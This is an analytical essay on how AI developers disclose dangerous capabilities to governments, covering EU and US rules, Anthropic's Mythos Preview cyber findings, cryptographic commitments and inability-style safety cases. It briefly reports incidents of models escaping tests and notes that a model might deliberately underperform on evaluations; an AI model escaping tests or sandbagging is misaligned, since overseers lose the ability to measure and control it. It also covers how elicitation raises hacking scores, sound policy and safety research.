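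Until August, the Commission needed a developer's agreement to get access to a model. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Article 92 of the Act now lets the Commission evaluate a model without waiting for the developer to offer access.

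The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

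On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, a problem that a duty to report can't fix on its own.

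### Voluntary access in the United States

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Cooperation since then has been voluntary. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, though Congress had never given it permanent legal standing. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions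 with reduced safeguards or none.

On June 2, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can choose those partners together. The order includes confidentiality terms and rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

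The order lets officials run their own tests, which is better than relying on a developer's account. But it doesn't require the developer to hand over its own results, so officials may never learn of an alarming internal result that their tests fail to reproduce. The order also covers only cyberattack capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although the Commerce Department's separate agreements might cover that model.

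Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that the framework could become close to mandatory, because a company that declined to take part would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's sources as saying that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, confidential disclosure to one government can delay disclosure to another.

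### Three bills in Congress

Congress has several bills that would replace invitations with duties. None of these three had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What a developer would have to disclose | To whom, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | The Commerce Department, within seven days of discovery | Introduced in the House |
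| FRONTIER Act | Information about its models, plans for managing severe risks, and safety incidents | Some to the public, with review by independent organizations | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, and under revision |
| American AI Security Act | The model itself, with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | The NSA, before first release and after substantial changes | Introduced on November 10 and referred to two House committees |

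The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a general duty to disclose dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would decide which models the act covers. According to a release from its sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, published in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, developers would have to report abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if no one had used them. They would also have to report evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself, and risks involving chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious reports within 48 hours.

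The seven days run from discovery, and Moran's release describes no duty to test, so a developer could avoid reporting by not testing. The release also does not make clear whether a developer would have to report a result like OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding on Astra. Because that finding is a statement about uncertainty, a lawyer could argue that the company had not discovered anything.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws and would largely replace them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government would license the independent organizations that review developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent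 catastrophic risk". Trahan has been rewriting the bill to require more incident reports and to override only weaker state laws, according to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require disclosures and audits of the use of AI to build new AI models. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make the access in the June order compulsory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give officials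 the model and the company's safety tests, so they could compare the two.

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a House and Senate under Democratic control.

### Why publishing a result can be dangerous

All these arrangements assume that some findings are too dangerous to publish. If a public report shows that a model can write working attacks, criminals learn that the model is worth trying, or worth stealing if it is unreleased. Publishing the prompts or tools that brought out the ability would save attackers the work of finding them. Rivals also learn from the report that the ability is achievable, and may hurry to match it.

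The risks of public disclosure depend on how much detail is released. Announcing that a model has passed a threshold reveals far less than publishing the test transcripts, and may add little if the company is already advertising the model's skill. The risks also depend on how much time defenders need. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days or weeks, so a short period of secrecy may be enough. New vaccines and controls on laboratory suppliers take much longer, which strengthens the case for keeping biological details secret but makes it harder to set an end date for the secrecy.

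Confidentiality can also make developers more willing to report, but it doesn't remove all their fears. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, found that companies worried about officials leaking their trade secrets and about damage to their reputations. Some results might also create legal problems. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could face penalties for receiving it, and proving that a model can design an illegal substance might require making it.

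### Who checks the regulator

The main objection to confidential reports is that outsiders can't tell whether the regulator assesses them well or acts on them. If a regulator receives an alarming report and still allows the release, the public sees the same thing as if the report had been reassuring. People can no longer infer much from the regulator's silence or from the company's, since the company may have told the regulator everything.

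In the United States, the Trump administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but by September had not published even the framework itself, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The details of the classified benchmarks may need protection, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it knew about. There is less obvious reason to hide which companies take part or what happens when officials and a developer disagree. The NSA's role is also a concern because the agency breaks into foreign computer systems and so has its own uses for the abilities it assesses. Nobody outside can check whether those uses affect its advice.

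European officials are under pressure too. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. If the Commission wanted to avoid another dispute, it could quietly accept a weak model report, and the published summary might not reveal this.

Publicity also helps regulators directly. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that confidential reporting missed things that journalists found. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Without press coverage or outside research to compare with company reports, a regulator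 would know less about what companies leave out.

### Designs that try to meet both concerns

O'Brien and colleagues modeled their plan on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes later. "Finders", such as developers, hired evaluators and independent researchers, would report a capability to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

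Their main example is an imaginary developer that discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Officials and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries and have them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. This outcome depends on officials being able to check the result, owners installing the patches, and the hostile country taking a year to build its model. But the example shows what a government could do with an early warning besides stopping a release.

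The plan would also fill gaps in both the United States and the EU. In the United States, the June order created a clearinghouse for software flaws and gave the NSA and CISA large roles, but developers have no duty to tell these defenders anything. The EU requires developers to report and has a central office to receive the reports, but the Code covers what developers must send in much more detail than who will use it to prepare defences.

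Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, focused on who should receive which information. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as a model's design and plans for future training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. The experts would advise the government on what to ask for, and could notice when the government misunderstood a report.

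This gives the regulator some informed critics without giving the information to every attacker. It also gives developers a reason to report voluntarily, though a company well ahead of its rivals would gain little from their reports. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a new method for controlling a model can also make it more capable. News that a rival has reached a dangerous capability could also speed up the race, even if the details stay secret.

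Neither group of experts and officials can fully substitute for the public, which doesn't choose them and can't hear their disagreements. A time limit on secrecy would help. Secrecy about a software flaw often ends once a patch is ready, but a dangerous capability may never have a fix, so officials could always find a reason to wait. The EU's Code already sets a limit of 30 business days for outside evaluators' findings, with an exception for dangerous findings. A similar rule could require governments to disclose at least that a model had crossed a threshold, and to give a reason for each further delay.

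## Claude Mythos Preview and how a capability can be proved without being published

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public because of its skill at attacking software. In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. California's law probably required Anthropic to publish some report once outside partners could use the model, but the company published far more than it had to.

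Anthropic also withheld the details of most of the flaws it had found, because more than 99% had no fix yet and anyone who read the details could have used them in an attack. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page announcing the programme.

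Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. They also compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, and the successful attacks tended to rely on the same two flaws, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

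Previously unknown flaws are better evidence of ability than known ones, because a model can't have memorized them from its training data. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on known flaws in Linux, the model sometimes referred to other people's published attack guides. But a developer can't safely show a new flaw to a sceptic while it remains unfixed.

### How a commitment works

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their secrecy made some claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they used cryptographic commitments, which let a developer prove later that it had a document on a certain date without showing it to anyone in the meantime.

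1. The developer writes up the finding in a file, such as a report on a flaw or a program that exploits it.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Anthropic used a version of a standard function, SHA-3, that gives 56 characters.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file private.
4. Once the software is fixed, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function on it and check that the fingerprints match.

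Attackers learn nothing from the fingerprint, because nobody has a practical way to recover the file from it. The developer also can't swap in a different file later, since nobody can in practice produce two files with the same fingerprint. Changing even one comma gives a completely different fingerprint. The file must be hard to guess, because an outsider could otherwise fingerprint guesses and look for a match, but a detailed technical report easily meets that condition.

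The April post listed 15 fingerprints for findings that included attacks on web browsers, a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software. Anthropic promised to reveal each file within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. In May it used the same method to open a public ledger of longer fingerprints for its findings in open-source software. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries.

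### What a fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint proves almost nothing until the developer reveals the file. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that their files could be empty. Readers in April therefore had only Anthropic's promise to reveal the files, though Anthropic could not break it unnoticed. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings in the ledger that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still unrevealed.

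If the revealed file matches the fingerprint, that proves the file existed when the fingerprint was published. Outsiders need their own copy of the fingerprint from that day, because a company can edit its own website. The dates in Anthropic's ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from the company's records and some are earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint.

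A developer could also commit to many files and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this with a rule in its *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a fingerprint from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore count the failures along with the successes.

Even when a finding is genuine, it gives a sceptic little evidence of how the developer obtained it. A report on a software flaw looks much the same whether a model found the flaw on the first try, after a thousand tries or with an expert's help.

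| What a sceptic may want to know | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether the finding existed by a certain date | The revealed file, and a fingerprint that outsiders saved on that date |
| Whether the flaw is real | A test of the revealed file, or a fix by the software's maintainers |
| Whether the model worked alone | Complete records of its work, or an outsider who repeats it |
| How often the model succeeds | A benchmark with a known number of tasks and attempts |
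| Whether other models can do the same | The same benchmark, run on those models with equal effort |

Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had found almost all the flaws without human help after a first instruction, and that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000 in total. The cost of a success matters because it determines how many attackers could afford one. None of the 15 fingerprints can confirm these claims.

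Two academic benchmarks provided success rates in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of success on 21 of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. No other model using the same tools reached that level on any of them. On ExploitGym's 898 known flaws, with some defences turned off and a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded in the intended way on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic tested its own models, but ExploitBench's creators checked its results and transcripts.

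### Why a developer would volunteer the news

Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. It expected other companies to build models with similar skills before long, and the maintainers of browsers and operating systems needed time to find and fix flaws first. This reason is credible, partly because the plan could hardly have worked in secret. More than 50 organizations had to know about the model to use it, and many more had to be persuaded to install fixes quickly.

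The news also helped Anthropic's business. After the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants five times its price for Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too risky. An announcement that a model is powerful and that its maker is handling it carefully appeals to both groups.

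It also put pressure on rivals, because customers could now take a company's silence about such skills as a sign of weakness. Anthropic invited other AI companies to join it in setting standards, which would have let Anthropic shape the rules those companies followed. In September, OpenAI likewise limited the strongest cyberattack abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, though it might well have done so even without Anthropic's example.

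Understanding AI suggests two less flattering reasons for the limited release. Anthropic was short of computing power, and a leaked draft announcement had described the model as very expensive to run. Rivals also learn from any model they can use, so withholding it could protect a lead. Neither reason explains why Anthropic publicized the flaws, but both suggest that it gave up less by not selling the model widely.

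### The charge of marketing

Suspicion had a precedent in GPT-2, whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019 over fears of misuse that turned out to be exaggerated. After Anthropic's first progress report on Glasswing, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of them, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

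Many of the flaws have since proved real. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic hired those firms, and the figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported. Fixes are stronger evidence, because they come from maintainers who gain nothing from Anthropic's publicity. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%, though these fixes cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview.

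The low share doesn't show that the other reports were wrong. Anthropic wrote in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a model can produce reports much faster than they can read them.

The claims about severity have held up less well. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published about five months after the announcement, compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger then had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received five supposed flaws and confirmed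 one. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, still thought tools like Claude were very useful for finding flaws.

The firms that Anthropic hired gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 88% of cases, a much higher rate of agreement than the maintainers had. The firms and the maintainers rated different sets of findings, and maintainers apply rules specific to their own projects. Even so, the maintainers' ratings are better evidence of how dangerous the flaws were, because maintainers know the software best.

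Schneier's claim that other models were just as good is partly right. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Mythos Preview had a larger lead in turning flaws into working attacks, and it scored far ahead on ExploitBench. Some evidence suggests it was also better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's May report, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though that comparison depends on how hard Mozilla searched each time. The report also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistage cyberattacks.

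The announcement was therefore good marketing for a capability that was largely real. A developer's commercial motive is a reason to check its claims, and outsiders could check much of this one within months because finding software flaws leads to fixes and public records.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some capabilities are easiest to prove by publishing everything. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two findings by Mythos Preview that affected no system in use. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that such an attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The other was subtler, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Experts may need to check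 claims like that even when a computer can verify the proof.

Later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on every day. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the AI companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

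The public learned of this gradually. On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers, and mentioned discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

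In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Both planned to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

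This disclosed that a capability existed but gave outsiders almost no way to judge it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts had struggled that week to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to rely on AI companies and "whisper networks" to make security decisions, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026).

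The companies' statement included no fingerprint of the findings. One would have revealed nothing, and would later have let anyone confirm what the companies knew on December 5. (The warnings about RSA and elliptic curves don't concern hash functions such as SHA-3, which produce these fingerprints.) But a fingerprint would not have helped Buterin decide what to do that week, because it can be checked only after the findings are published, and replacing the encryption used across the internet could take years.

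Outsiders had to rely on people who had seen more. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists the discovery was new and valid. This is stronger evidence than a company's word alone, but the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, so its judgement may not have been fully independent.

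It is also unclear how much of the research continues. The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause it, and VandeHei writes that some may not have. The Block, citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes the joint statement as a sign that testing continues. The last two accounts could both be right if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but still test what each model can do before release. Reuters' sources also said that the NSA was considering a rule that would let it see significant findings first. If it adopts that rule, the public might depend on official assurances more often.

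A developer can commit to a flaw, an exploit or a mathematical proof because it has something to put in the file, but if its model lacks an ability, it has only a record of failures. It could commit to its test plan and then to every transcript, which would let it prove later that it had not hidden an inconvenient run. Anthropic could have done this for Opus 4.6, which produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts on Firefox. The file would have proved that the attempts took place, but no file could have proved that the same model would still fail with better tools, more attempts or further training.

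## What it takes to show that a model cannot do something

A developer needs an argument to get from a record of failed attempts to the conclusion that a model is safe. Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries use a form of argument called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The paper traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

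The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Developers make this argument, usually implicitly, whenever they release a model on the grounds that it scored below a capability threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spells out the argument for cyberattacks, listing the evidence each step needs and its "defeaters", the reasons it might fail.

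The template's worked example is a "technical non-expert" who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Suppose the target is a power company. The developer wants to show that its model would not make this novice as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind arguments of this kind. Barnett and Thiergart, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to halt development if a company can't justify these assumptions. Together, the template and the list require the developer to establish five things.

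| Link in the argument | What it means for the power company |
|---|---|
| The list of threats is complete | The novice has no easier way to use the model against the company |
| The test task is necessary for the harm | A model that fails the test can't help the novice attack the company |
| Elicitation was as good as an attacker's | The testers got at least as much out of the model as the novice could |
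| The score is below a justified threshold | With the model's help, the novice still does worse than an apprentice |
| The result will last | Later tools or training won't lift the model over the threshold |

### Listing the threats

Goemans and colleagues combine types of attacker, method and target, and look for the combinations that demand the least skill, rather than trying to list every possible attack. They reason that if a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be of much concern for other attacks.

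This works only if models find tasks difficult in roughly the order that people do. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some evidence that progress is less orderly. It reports that newer models did better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A model might therefore fail at a basic attack on the power company and manage a harder one, so the developer should test a range of difficulties.

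The template relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack. If one appears, the developer revises the safety case and, if necessary, takes the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm might come before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need their help to know what to test.

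Barnett and Thiergart accept that a list of threats could be good enough when the worry is misuse by people, since testers only have to think of everything an attacker would. If the worry is a model acting on its own, testers would also have to anticipate methods that no human has ever thought of.

### Choosing a task that stands in for the harm

Developers test models on proxy tasks, safe exercises that stand in for harmful ones, because they can't let a novice use a model to attack a real power company. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a string of characters in a computer system and the model must break in to read it. One set of challenges tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them.

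The proxy must be an ability that any successful attacker would need. Even if the model fails every challenge about finding flaws, the novice might still use it to adapt a published attack to software that the power company hasn't updated, or to write an email that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. Neither requires finding a new flaw. Without separate tests for these routes, the developer can claim only that the model doesn't help the novice find new flaws.

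Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, relied partly on a proxy test when deciding whether to release the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The test used five small simulated networks that they expected any cybersecurity professional to be able to break into. They argued that a good score wouldn't prove that a model had reached OpenAI's High threshold, but a bad one would strongly suggest that it lacked skills needed to carry out attacks by itself. That seems right for attacks by the model alone, but it is less convincing when a person can take over whenever the model gets stuck.

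Trials in which people work with the model come closer to real misuse, but they are expensive, and the participants may not be as determined as a real attacker. Developers also have a commercial reason to pick tasks that their models do badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders validate the choice of tasks, which requires the developer to let them see the tasks.

### How far better elicitation raises scores

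A failed test can't establish the upper limit of what a model could do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart consider this a limitation of all behavioural testing. For misuse, however, testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers could, even if they don't find its true limit.

Developers have some advantages over outside attackers in finding out what a model can do. They can test a version that refuses nothing and retrain it for the task, while the public uses a monitored service. Developers lose much of this advantage if someone steals the weights or they publish them. If the threat is the model itself, drawing out more capability than human attackers could is not enough, and the model might also deliberately underperform in tests.

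The novice attacking the power company is unlikely to retrain a model but could download a tool built by an expert. The testers therefore have to use tools as good as the best in circulation, rather than only what the novice could build alone.

Older results show how much testers can underestimate a model. In one 2024 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities.

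More recently, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attackers could improve an open model with eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The researchers tried giving the model more and longer attempts, having it revise its prompts after each failure, training it on its own successes, and redesigning its workflow. Within the eight hours, they could raise its score on a set of high-school hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting point.

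Testers can also let a model work longer. They usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because long runs cost more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than the original tests had used, and let them submit up to 999 answers.

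| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in this study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
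| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on the test's own scale |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in programming were small partly because testers already use generous budgets there. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised programming scores by about 25%. But medical scores levelled off within a very small budget, so extra computing doesn't help in every field.

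A larger token budget helps a great deal with cyberattacks. McFadyen and colleagues also examined ten models' results on AISI's hacking challenges, and every model was still improving when it reached the cap of 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Another AISI test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could.

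One reason may be that an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so the model can discard what failed and keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if it didn't.

Other attempts to improve elicitation have achieved little. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the specialized coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither product was significantly better on METR's tasks. When Claude Code seemed to need more tokens, METR quadrupled its token budget, but the result barely changed.

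Wallace and colleagues made the most serious attempt to simulate an attacker. They retrained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, using OpenAI's best internal methods and assuming an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and three further methods each added no more than four percentage points. Most failures had general causes that the retraining did not fix, such as misusing tools, managing time badly or stopping too soon. Retraining helped much more in biology, partly because it removed the model's refusals.

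A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction for weak elicitation. It has to vary the effort on its own tests and see whether the score keeps rising. If the score stays flat over a wide range of effort, more of the same effort probably won't change it, though a different method still might.

### What a hundred failures prove

The developer also needs a threshold to compare the score with. Goemans and colleagues would set it by testing people. If unaided novices solve 5 of 50 challenges and apprentices solve 20, for example, the model is over the threshold when it helps novices solve 20. A careful developer would set its own limit lower, because tests can understate what the model can do.

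Even a score of zero does not prove that a model cannot do a task. Suppose the model tries 100 times to find a flaw in the kind of software that the power company uses, and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. This is about 5% when p is 3%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is no higher than about 3%.

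As a rule of thumb, if every attempt fails, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring that bound down to 0.1%.

An attacker may still find a success rate of 0.1% useful. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000), while a developer that makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, even with the 50-million-token cap, so 1,000 attempts would cost around $10,000.

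Whether an attacker gets 1,000 attempts depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those that change or respond. The novice could search a private copy of the power company's software as often as the budget allows, but repeated attempts to log in to the live system would lock the account or raise an alarm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker working offline might manage this, but that it would probably deter one who had to go unnoticed on a live system.

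The 3% bound also assumes that the 100 attempts are independent. If the developer tried each of ten challenges ten times, and a model that fails a challenge once always fails it, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to 26%. One fault in the test can also invalidate many attempts. When METR investigated some surprising failures in its comparison of scaffolds, it found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

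The testers' prompts may also differ from the ones an attacker would use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, and a developer who tries 100 prompts at random will probably miss the one that works. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it with others.

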